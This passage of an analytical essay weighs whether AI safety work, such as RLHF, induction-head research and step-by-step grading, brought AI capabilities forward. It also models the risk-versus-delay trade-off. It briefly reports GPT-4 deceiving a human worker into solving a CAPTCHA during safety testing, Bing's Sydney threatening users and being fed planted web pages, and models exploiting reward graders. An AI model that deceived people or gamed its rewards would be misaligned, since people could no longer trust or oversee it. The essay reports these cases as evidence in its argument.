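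For a 104-day head start to save even eight weeks, the boom would have to have more than doubled the pace of progress, and 16 weeks is longer than the entire head start. Habryka's estimate therefore requires that the boom would otherwise have started more than 104 days later, or that the early start had some lasting effect, such as new competitors. If the boom would have started two years later without ChatGPT, the same 10% increase in pace would have saved about nine and a half weeks.

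Some evidence supports the shorter delay. In May 2024 Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. He said everyone at the company who tried the early instruction-following versions got very excited, although the model sometimes made things up or gave "pretty unhinged" answers. According to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), some of the team wanted to hold ChatGPT back and build it on GPT-4 instead. If OpenAI had done that, the public would probably have got a better chatbot a few months later.

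However, this is evidence about the launch, not about RLHF, because OpenAI also used its existing instruction-following methods, including RLHF, on GPT-4. Without RLHF, both products would have needed a substitute, and if it had been much worse, the delay could have been longer than 104 days.

### How good was the substitute?

OpenAI sold access to two versions of GPT-3.5 that differed mainly in how it fine-tuned them. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that text-davinci-002 learned by supervised fine-tuning, while text-davinci-003, which came out days before ChatGPT, learned by reinforcement learning against a reward model. (Scale sells the kind of human ratings that RLHF requires.) Christiano had seen comparisons of the two that suggested a real but modest improvement. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said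 the newer model got higher ratings from people "without being fundamentally more capable".

This supports Christiano, but the comparison is imperfect. OpenAI warned that it might have trained the two models on different data. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human feedback, though without reinforcement learning. It was trained on human-written answers and on the model's own answers that people had rated 7 out of 7. Some people call both methods RLHF. If we use the term that broadly, the substitute was partly a product of the same research.

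Ouyang and colleagues' experiments support Habryka's view. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone 73% of the time, a large difference for a technique that supposedly works only slightly better than imitation. But this figure overstates RLHF's advantage over the best alternative, because the supervised model had a single round of training on human-written answers, and Schulman told Patel that one round isn't enough. A model can't perfectly imitate even excellent human answers, because some contain things it couldn't have produced itself. Schulman would have had people edit the model's own answers, trained the model on the edited versions, and repeated this several times. He thought that with GPT-3.5 and enough rounds of this, an outsider could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT, though not easily.

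Six months after ChatGPT's launch, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested in *LIMA* how well a chatbot could perform when trained by imitation alone. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote others themselves. On 300 test prompts, people judged the resulting model's answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases.

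| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT and GPT-3 | people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time |
| InstructGPT and GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt | preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time |
| InstructGPT and GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time |
| LIMA and text-davinci-003 | found LIMA equal or better 65% of the time |
| LIMA and Google's Bard | found LIMA equal or better 58% of the time |
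| LIMA and GPT-4 | found LIMA equal or better 43% of the time |

LIMA's results don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because they count ties in LIMA's favour and LIMA started from a different base model than text-davinci-003. Zhou and colleagues also wrote their examples in the style of a helpful AI assistant when millions of people had already used one and knew what it should sound like, an advantage nobody had in 2021. LIMA is good evidence that companies could have made an impressive chatbot without reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that any would have done so before they had ChatGPT as an example.

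### Avoiding embarrassing answers

A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its average ones. Habryka argued that RLHF mattered most for the worst answers, because it gave developers finer control over what a model would say, and controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. techyes reports that Meta took its Galactica model offline shortly before ChatGPT's launch, after the model generated false research. Christiano had made a related point in another discussion, calling confident false statements a major obstacle to any release by Google.

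Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, seemed to confirm Habryka's view in February 2023, when it insulted and threatened some of its users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method had produced something "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

The argument depends on a guess about how Sydney was trained. Another participant in the discussion thought that Microsoft had done supervised fine-tuning badly. For instance, Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find, which nobody could do to ChatGPT at the time. Sydney's failures are evidence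 that a badly trained chatbot can embarrass a large company, but not that RLHF was the only way to avoid this.

Ouyang and colleagues' safety measurements don't give RLHF a clear advantage either. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers to tasks such as summarising, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. But the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic. That may be because its answers were very short or poor, since people also liked them least in this test. When asked to be toxic, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better.

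LIMA's training set included only 13 examples of how to deal with harmful requests. The model still answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only six of the ten in which the user had bad intentions. No cautious company would release a chatbot that helped with four malicious requests in ten. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether a few thousand such examples would have been enough, and Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

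Existing chatbots are also ambiguous evidence. Google had built LaMDA, and Meena before it, without RLHF, but had not made either into a product like ChatGPT. Perhaps they weren't safe enough to release, as Habryka's argument implies. But Schulman described them as designed mostly for fun, with the model playing a character, rather than for practical tasks such as rewriting a user's code. The start-up Character.AI did release a role-playing chatbot, which impressed many people. It appeared to rely mainly on prompts and on fine-tuning with role-play dialogue, though outsiders couldn't rule out that it also used RLHF.

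### What the launch itself added

OpenAI did not expect a boom. Willison (2023) quotes a report that many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice ChatGPT's launch. Others bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. According to techyes, the team had considered chatbots an unremarkable field with no successful precedents.

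If the company that built the technology underestimated demand by a factor of ten or more, its rivals probably did too. This makes it less likely that one of them was about to launch something similar, which is evidence that the boom was not imminent. It also makes it unlikely that anyone in 2017 could have foreseen how much a safety project on simulated robots would contribute to the boom.

OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5 early in 2022, and developers could pay to use versions of it for months before ChatGPT launched. In an interview published by the venture capital firm a16z, one speaker called ChatGPT and the models sold to developers "fundamentally the same technology", with RLHF as perhaps a small difference, but said the public reacted totally differently. This fits the pattern of GPT-3, which also caused the most excitement when people outside the company could try it.

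The chat format gave the model a new interface, but Schulman told Patel that it also improved the training. Contractors who worked on earlier models had to judge whether text was a "helpful" continuation of a prompt, which confused both them and the model. When asked to write what a helpful robot would say in a conversation, people knew intuitively what to do. Their data became more consistent, and the model became more coherent and better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. Human feedback worked better because of the chat format, so we can't neatly divide ChatGPT's success between RLHF and the interface, as both sides of the exchange tended to do.

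The people who decided to launch were also different from those who did the research. Christiano pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before ChatGPT and had used it for research without publicity, even though its leaders believed a demonstration would help them raise money. In his view, critics should object when a laboratory deliberately creates hype, not when safety research makes a product more useful, because avoiding such research "just doesn't slow down progress very much." This is a persuasive argument about blame but a weaker one about cause and effect, because a safety team that gives its employer a more marketable model can expect the employer to market it eventually.

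### Would another laboratory have developed RLHF?

Several companies were using RLHF by 2023, but most of the early ones got it from the same people, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that any of them could have developed it. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote the 2017 and 2019 papers before they helped to found Anthropic. Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019. DeepMind had been involved from the start, since Leike and two of his co-authors on the 2017 paper worked there at the time. Leike later moved to OpenAI and took over its alignment team. These laboratories are like the discoverer's former students in the earlier example, so they don't count as fully independent rivals.

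The clearest independent case comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany and Bar-Ilan University in Israel. In September 2019, the same month as Ziegler and colleagues' paper, Böhm, Gao and colleagues published *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles, then used it to train summarising programs by reinforcement learning. People rated the resulting summaries above those of the best existing systems. Böhm and colleagues tried two ways of training the reward model, and the better one used essentially the same formula for comparisons as OpenAI did.

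Böhm and colleagues wanted a better way to judge summaries, and their motive had nothing to do with dangerous AI. Researchers normally used ROUGE, an automatic score that counts how many word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. Böhm and colleagues found that human readers did not consider more than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores to be good. Other academics had already used human feedback to train programs for translation and dialogue. The rediscovery time for summarising was therefore about zero.

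The lead was probably longer for a general assistant. Böhm and colleagues worked on one narrow task with comparatively small models, and Ziegler and colleagues noted that they aimed to study human feedback more generally and with more compute. Someone still had to apply the method to a model the size of GPT-3 and to every kind of request. That took OpenAI another two and a half years, with a dedicated team and paying customers whose prompts it could use.

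GPT-3 was hard for customers to use because it continued a text instead of answering it, so a question might produce more questions. Other groups were already working on this problem in a different way. In 2021 Google's FLAN project, and another called T0, fine-tuned language models on large collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on these collections, it did somewhat worse than when they fine-tuned it on their own contractors' answers, and people preferred InstructGPT's output to its output nearly 80% of the time. They thought the data was the reason, since the collections consisted largely of tasks with answers that a computer can check, while more than half of what OpenAI's customers wanted was open-ended writing and brainstorming. Another company with its own customers would soon have noticed this mismatch too.

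This suggests that without safety research, instruction-following models would have arrived at most a year or two later, and possibly no later, though the first ones would have been worse. Christiano thought that Schulman, as a specialist in reinforcement learning, would obviously have done RLHF "or something else equally good" once GPT-3 had drawn him to language models. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things, but nobody made that argument, so evidence can't settle how Schulman would have reacted.

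In a later interview, Schulman went further and said that with full hindsight a few people could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*. If he is right, a small team could have built it about four years before anyone did, so the fact that something is possible doesn't mean it will happen soon. Whoever finally saw that it was worth doing may therefore have mattered a good deal.

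Christiano argued that if people concerned about safety had accelerated AI, they had done so mainly by helping to train large language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI intended as an advance in capabilities, rather than through the research on human feedback that critics blamed. The two kinds of work are hard to separate, because the 2019 RLHF team had to build much of the infrastructure for working with language models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2, and some of the same people later worked on GPT-3. As a rough rule, Christiano expected that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and paid no attention to spillovers, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn this.

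### What later work on post-training adds

*Post-training* is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text, including supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities before post-training, and that post-training mostly teaches it which style to answer in. If this is true, RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use rather than adding new ones, so it could bring very powerful AI closer mainly by attracting money and attention to AI.

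Researchers have since questioned whether the evidence supports such a broad claim. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that experiments like LIMA show only that simple methods can achieve some of what post-training does, not how much of it is superficial, which the paper tries to measure. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds the hypothesis too vague, because its supporters make different claims about whether a few examples, changes to a few parameters, or a good prompt would be enough. The paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that can produce it.

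Even if the hypothesis was roughly right about the chatbots of 2023, post-training has become more important since. In 2024, Patel remarked that the current GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher than the original on the Elo rating scale, and Schulman agreed that most of the gain came from post-training. A 100-point lead means that people prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. The three versions of Claude Sonnet mentioned earlier also suggest that later training can add a lot, since they were almost equally good at predicting text but not equally capable.

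Christiano and Habryka's 2023 estimates are harder to rely on now because they predate reasoning models such as o1 and R1. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, but often reward answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, instead of answers that people like. This training improves the abilities that matter most for AI research, whereas Christiano had said that RLHF did not appear to improve them.

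RLHF gave OpenAI several years of practice in using reinforcement learning on large language models. If that practice brought reasoning models forward by even a few months, it could matter more than ChatGPT's launch did. But reinforcement learning was already a large field, and its specialists were bound to try it on language models once those were good enough to learn from it. None of the RLHF pioneers founded DeepSeek, yet it had a working reasoning model soon after o1-preview. However, its researchers could by then read everything that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had published about RLHF, so we can't infer from its speed how long it would have needed without that work.

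## Which other cases are disputed, and how can they be judged?

RLHF is the best-known case, but critics have named several others, from a paper on the inner workings of language models to the founding of OpenAI itself. In each of them a capability followed some safety work, which doesn't show that the work brought the capability forward. Four tests help to judge whether it did:

- Use: did the people behind the later advance cite the safety result, and did they build on it?
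- Substitutes: could they have used something else that already existed?
- Rivals: was anyone else close to the same result?
- Importance: did the later advance make much difference to AI?

Citation is weak evidence of use, because authors cite many papers that didn't change what they did. Stronger evidence is that the system gets worse when someone removes the borrowed part. Substitutes and rivals determine how long the head start was, and importance determines how much of it carries through to a later milestone. A case that clearly fails one test therefore produced little speed-up, however well it does on the others.

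### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

If a story mentions "Inspector Lestrade" once, a language model will probably predict "Lestrade" when it reads "Inspector" again. Parts of the model called *induction heads* do this by looking back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying whatever came after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, argues that these heads play a major role in how models learn from the text they are reading. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and was motivated by safety.

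In December of the same year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used the idea to design H3, a new architecture intended to improve state space models. These models process text using a running memory of fixed size. A transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. State space models needed less computation on long texts but were worse at language.

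To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, taken from Olsson and colleagues, a model has to recall which symbol followed a special marker. In associative recall, it has to remember several pairs of symbols. S4D, an existing state space model, scored 36% on the first task and 86% on the second, while a transformer's attention mechanism scored 100% on both.

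They built H3 to supply what was missing. One part stores the last few symbols, so it can detect when a particular one has just appeared. Another part can then keep the next symbol for the rest of the text. H3 scored 100% and 99.8%, and it also predicted ordinary text better than earlier state space models.

This case easily passes the first half of the use test, since Fu and colleagues said that these tasks motivated the design. But they could have found the weakness without Anthropic's paper, because S4D also visibly fell short on associative recall, a task from a 2016 paper on neural networks with fast-changing memories. Its score of 86% on that task was less alarming, though, than its 36% on the task from Anthropic's paper.

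Their results also provide a rough counterfactual, because they compared H3 with Gated State Spaces, a rival design that wasn't built around the two tasks. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

| Model (about 125 million parameters) | On its own | With two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | – |

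H3 was much better than its rival when neither had attention layers, but adding two nearly eliminated the difference. This matters because developers of large models have mostly adopted designs that mix attention with other layers. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), models built purely from H3's successors Mamba and Hyena have stayed below 15 billion parameters, while large models such as Kimi K3 keep some full attention layers.

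### From H3 to Kimi K3

H3 influenced current models partly through Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023), which also tested its design on induction heads and called the task surprisingly predictive of how well a language model learns from context. But Gu and Dao found H3's approach insufficient, since it scored 57% on a task that requires a model to copy some symbols and ignore others. Replacing H3's memory with one that stores information selectively, which was their own idea, raised the score to 99.7%.

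The part of H3 that remembers the last few symbols has lasted longer. It developed into the *short convolution*, which mixes each word's representation with those of the few words before it. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, traced the short convolutions in Mamba and similar designs back to H3. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) describes the one in DeltaNet, another architecture with a fixed-size memory, as a generalisation of H3's component.

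Later designs depend on the short convolution. Allen-Zhu found that without it, Mamba's second version did no better than a simpler architecture. In the experiments in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), the original Mamba couldn't learn associative recall without it. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) reports that removing it also made Gated DeltaNet, a successor to DeltaNet, worse at predicting text.

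In a 2023 debate about H3, one participant argued that no advance inspired by interpretability had yet contributed to the best models. That is harder to maintain now. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, list the designs of eleven leading open-weight models as of September 2026, and five use Gated DeltaNet or a related design, Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers among Kimi K3's 93, and Moonshot kept all 69 in K3.1 Pro. The diagram of such a layer in Raschka's notes shows convolutions.

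The substitute test greatly weakens the case, however. *Primer* (2021) describes an automated search for better transformers that added short convolutions to the attention mechanism months before Olsson and colleagues published. Adding these convolutions was one of the two changes that helped most reliably. Allen-Zhu later arrived at a similar component from experiments with averaging neighbouring words, and learned of Primer only afterwards. This wasn't a fully independent rediscovery, because Allen-Zhu knew of H3 and used the H3 team's code. Even averaging with fixed random weights helped noticeably, so there seem to be many ways to find the idea. DeltaNet's method of updating its memory also came from separate work in 2021.

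Any speed-up is probably small as well. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's announcement of K3, puts the combined gain from all its changes in architecture, training and data at about 2.5 times the efficiency of K2. At the sixfold yearly pace that Ho and colleagues estimated, that is about six months of progress. If short convolutions contributed a twentieth of it, they sped up progress by about nine days, before allowing for substitutes. K3 also trailed the best closed models, whose developers don't disclose their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether the idea has advanced the frontier.

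### Grading reasoning step by step

In May 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues. They had people label individual steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong, and collected about 800,000 labels. They trained a reward model to predict these labels, then used it to pick the best of many attempted solutions to each new problem. The solutions it picked were right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

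Part of the motive for step-by-step grading was safety. A model rewarded only for correct answers may reach them by reasoning that nobody would approve of, while step-by-step grading rewards reasoning that people have checked. Lightman and colleagues were pleased that the safer method also worked better, since this gave developers a reason to adopt it. The better performance also makes the method a candidate for spillover.

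Sixteen months later OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues regard the 2023 paper and OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, known for his work on poker-playing AI, as early signs that the company was working towards reasoning models. Lightman and several co-authors contributed to o1.

None of this shows that OpenAI used the grading method to train o1. The company hasn't published o1's training method, and the 2023 experiments used the grader only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The team may have reused its grading method, or only its data and its experience with mathematics problems.

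Researchers at DeepMind, a rival lab, had already compared rewarding reasoning steps with rewarding final answers in November 2022, half a year before OpenAI's paper. On school mathematics problems, the two methods produced about the same number of correct answers, but rewarding the steps led to sounder reasoning.

The best evidence of a substitute comes from DeepSeek's paper on R1. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct final answers and correct formatting. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, close to that of an early o1 model. The paper lists reward models that grade each step among its unsuccessful approaches, because steps were hard to define and check, and a model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

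DeepSeek's R1 shows that a developer could build a reasoning model without grading individual steps. But DeepSeek built it after o1-preview had shown that reasoning models worked, and it had experimented with step-level rewards in early 2024. We can't tell from R1 whether step-by-step grading helped OpenAI build a reasoning model first, perhaps by producing an encouraging result when rewards for final answers still looked unpromising.

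If it did, even a modest head start could have mattered, because reasoning models have been important since. An inside account of how OpenAI developed o1 would do more to settle the question than further comparison of the two methods.

### GPT-4's evaluation and AutoGPT

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let ARC Evals (now METR) test whether the model could act on its own in dangerous ways. OpenAI described the tests in the system card, a safety report published with the model. The evaluators connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate tasks to copies of itself. In one well-known episode, GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to have a vision impairment.

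About two weeks later a developer released AutoGPT, a hugely popular program that has GPT-4 break a goal into tasks and carry them out in sequence. One participant in an online discussion suggested that the system card had inspired AutoGPT, but guessed that it had sped things up by a few weeks at most, because many other people were already building similar things.

The evidence of use is hearsay, although the timing fits. There were many substitutes. LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, had been available since October 2022. That month, researchers at Princeton and Google also published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and taking actions. BabyAGI, a similar program to AutoGPT, appeared within days of AutoGPT's release.

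AutoGPT also did little useful work, since it often got stuck or repeated itself. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic was the first to combine a capable model with good software for running it as an agent, in Claude Code, which became generally available in May 2025. The long wait between AutoGPT and Claude Code suggests that agents depended more on better models than on the idea of running a model in a loop. If the system card did bring programs like AutoGPT forward by three weeks, and 2% of the field's later progress depended on them, very powerful AI would arrive about ten hours sooner.

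### Founding and staffing OpenAI and Anthropic

Some critics think the safety community sped up AI more by helping to build companies than by publishing papers. People who worried about dangerous AI helped to found, fund and staff two of the companies that have since done the most to advance AI. If starting a company counts as capabilities work, the safety community may be responsible for a substantial part of the past decade's progress, even if all its papers were harmless. Christiano similarly thinks that safety-minded people accelerated AI mainly by helping to train large language models.

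Some of the evidence comes from the founders of AI companies. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that in his opinion Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to warn that such AI could be catastrophic. Altman credited him with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took its goal seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Jaan Tallinn, who had long funded safety research, led their first investment round of $124 million.

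This case passes the tests of use and importance more clearly than any paper does. OpenAI made GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1, and Anthropic made Claude. The dispute is about who would have taken the two companies' place.

Google was the obvious candidate to build these models if OpenAI hadn't. Its researchers invented the transformer, and it had more computing power than OpenAI and a working chatbot. But it didn't train a model like GPT-3 or release a product like ChatGPT before OpenAI did, and Rethink Priorities attributed part of the delay to Google not realising how useful such models were. People who expected very powerful AI had a reason to try scaling even when others thought it was just an expensive experiment.

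On the other hand, two of the engineers behind Google's chatbot left in 2021 to found Character.AI because they were frustrated that Google wouldn't release their work. They wanted to make a popular product and didn't need a theory about dangerous AI to motivate them. The people who built OpenAI would also have worked somewhere else if it hadn't existed. Dario Amodei worked at Baidu and then Google before joining, and he might have pushed for larger models at Google.

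A company's founders are harder to replace than its staff. If an engineer turned down a job at OpenAI in 2019, someone else could fill it, but nobody else was waiting to start the company. It is also unclear how much safety concerns contributed to the founding. Ambition, curiosity and rivalry with Google mattered too, and some of the founders might have started an AI company even if they had never read a warning about AI risk.

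Both sides support their views with imagined histories. In one, OpenAI never exists, Google keeps its language models unreleased, and the race between companies starts much later or stays less intense. Many people who describe this history are confident that the world would be safer.

A speculative essay imagines a history in which nobody ever worries about very powerful AI. Cloud companies develop language models as dull office software, and the public notices them only in 2025. Around 2027 the companies find out how much larger models can do, and by then they have much better chips and no safety research to draw on. Progress starts later but then goes faster. The author concedes that a story isn't evidence. One commenter replied that a maker of companion chatbots might have discovered large language models anyway, leading to a history similar to ours.

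The second history is meant to defend the safety community, but it includes the critics' main factual claim, that AI would have developed more slowly at first. It differs from their account on how long the delay would have lasted and whether it would have helped. Latecomers would certainly have caught up to some extent, since the cost of training a model like GPT-3 fell steeply within two years. Suppose that without these companies the first such model would have appeared three years later. If better hardware then let developers recover two thirds of the lost time, founding the companies brought very powerful AI forward by a year, or by 3.6 months if they recovered nine tenths.

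### Ranking the cases

The table ranks the cases by the strength of the evidence that safety-motivated work made AI more capable sooner.

| Case | Use | Substitutes | Rivals | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding and staffing companies | clear | other companies, probably slower | Google had the means but not the conviction | very large |
| Induction heads and H3 | well documented | a 2016 recall task, Primer's convolutions | several similar architectures | modest, and visible only in open-weight models |
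| Step-by-step grading | plausible but undisclosed | rewards for final answers | DeepMind | large for reasoning models, unknown for the grading |
| GPT-4's evaluation and AutoGPT | hearsay | LangChain, ReAct | BabyAGI, within days | very small |

The founding of the companies comes first. Its counterfactual is the most speculative, but the speed-up is large under almost any assumption about who would have replaced them. RLHF would come second, since OpenAI plainly used it in an important product and the argument is mostly about how good the substitute was.

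H3 probably had a smaller effect than step-by-step grading, and it ranks higher only because outsiders can trace each link from the safety paper to the later models. If OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with a step-by-step grader, step-by-step grading would rank above H3.

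## What is a few months' difference worth?

In most of these cases, a plausible speed-up is days or weeks. Whether it does harm depends on what people gain by having very powerful AI sooner and how much danger they could avert by having it later.

### The break-even condition

Let B be the benefit of having very powerful AI for one extra year if all goes well, and let V be the total value of a good outcome. Each extra year of preparation lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would destroy V, and r is the size of that fall. If AI arrives a year sooner, people gain B and lose an expected r × V, so earlier arrival is worth it if

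B > rV

V is easiest to measure in years of benefit, which makes B equal to 1. The break-even r is then 1/50, or 2 percentage points a year, if V is 50 years, and 0.01 percentage points a year if V is 10,000 years.

The length of the speed-up multiplies both sides of the condition, so it cancels out. Suppose r is 1 percentage point a year and a paper brings very powerful AI forward by 3.6 days, which raises the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 10,000. If V is 50 years, people gain 3.6 days of benefit and lose 1.8, so the paper does a little good. If V is 10,000 years, they still gain 3.6 days but lose about a year. Evidence that someone else would soon have found the idea makes either effect smaller, but it can't turn a harm into a benefit.

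The fall in risk has to be a net figure. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay gives people more time to make AI safe but also prolongs their exposure to other dangers, such as synthetic biology, that advanced AI could reduce. If a year's delay cuts the risk from AI by 1 percentage point and adds 0.3 points of other risk, r is 0.7.

So even someone who thinks V is practically infinite shouldn't wait forever. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), it is best to launch once another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by no more than that year adds in background risk. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

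V may also depend on when very powerful AI arrives. *Are short AI timelines really higher-leverage?* estimates that the future is worth 30–50% more on a medium timeline than on a short one, mainly because an early arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely. It also estimates that the future is worth 55–90% more on a medium timeline than on a long one, because a long timeline would give authoritarian governments more influence. If these estimates are right, delay helps up to a point and then does harm.

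### A billion years or a few centuries

The classic case for putting safety ahead of speed is Bostrom's 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom first argued that delay wastes an enormous amount if humanity could one day settle other galaxies, because their stars burn unused in the meantime. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk (the risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. That implies a V of more than a billion years.

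V can be that large only if humanity is likely to survive that long. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive only 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 more centuries. According to a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad concluded that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if a fairly short period of danger is followed by centuries that each carry less than 1% risk and become more and more valuable. Thorstad examined three arguments for expecting such a future and found none convincing.

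| Assumption about the future | V in years of benefit | Break-even r (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk of extinction per century | 400 | 0.25 |
| 1% risk of extinction per century | 9,900 | 0.01 |
| *Astronomical Waste* | over 1 billion | under 0.0000001 |

People who have thought about this trade-off give answers between these extremes. In an online discussion, one participant would accept 0.002 percentage points of existential risk to get very powerful AI a year sooner, which implies a V of 50,000 years. The same participant would accept 0.1 percentage points after allowing for the chance that something goes wrong during the delay and leaves AI in worse hands. Another guessed that society would accept about 0.01 percentage points.

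The condition also assumes that a catastrophe destroys all of V. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that the step from Bostrom's 2003 argument to slowing AI down relies on non-utilitarian assumptions. If the AI systems that displaced humanity went on to lead good lives, for example, a utilitarian would have to count those lives, and the loss would be smaller than V.

### Counting only people who are alive today

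Two decades later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked a different question, namely which launch date would be best for people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to launch, launching now with a probability x of killing everybody increases life expectancy when

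(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%.

When people can choose the date, they should accept much less risk. In each year of waiting in Bostrom's basic timing model, one person in 40 dies and safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion. Suppose the risk is now 20%. A year's delay deprives 2.5% of people of an 80% chance of a very long life, which is equivalent to 2 percentage points of risk. Everyone else gets an extra year of ordinary life, which reduces the loss to about 1.9 points. Waiting is worthwhile if safety work lowers the risk by more than that in a year, which is nearly the same threshold as for a V of 50 years.

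The table gives the best waiting time for a few of the cases Bostrom calculated:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime if safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

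Many readers objected to the premise. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complained that Bostrom leaves out future generations, most of what living people want, and whether they consent. Häggström thinks ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Another critic noted that Bostrom's simplest model would also approve of killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since that averages 42 years per person.

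A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse concern for existing people alone. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so it is worth studying separately.

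This matters for safety papers because people disagree much more about V than about rediscovery times. If r is 1 percentage point a year, a speed-up does harm when V is more than 100 years. Someone who gives even modest weight to future generations will probably conclude that a speed-up does harm, unless they expect humanity to die out soon anyway or think an extra year of preparation would achieve very little.

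### Which week is lost?

A year of preparation reduces risk more in some years than in others. Suppose 100 people worked on AI safety in 2018 and 5,000 will be working on it in the last year before very powerful AI. If a paper published in 2018 brings that AI forward by one week, how much safety work does the world lose?

If the number of safety researchers depends on the date, the field grows on its usual schedule, but very powerful AI arrives a week early and the final week of work is lost. That week would have had 5,000 people working, so the world loses 5,000 person-weeks. But if people join the field in response to AI progress, the field also grows a week earlier. The final week still happens with 5,000 people working, and the lost week is one from 2018, when only 100 people would have been working.

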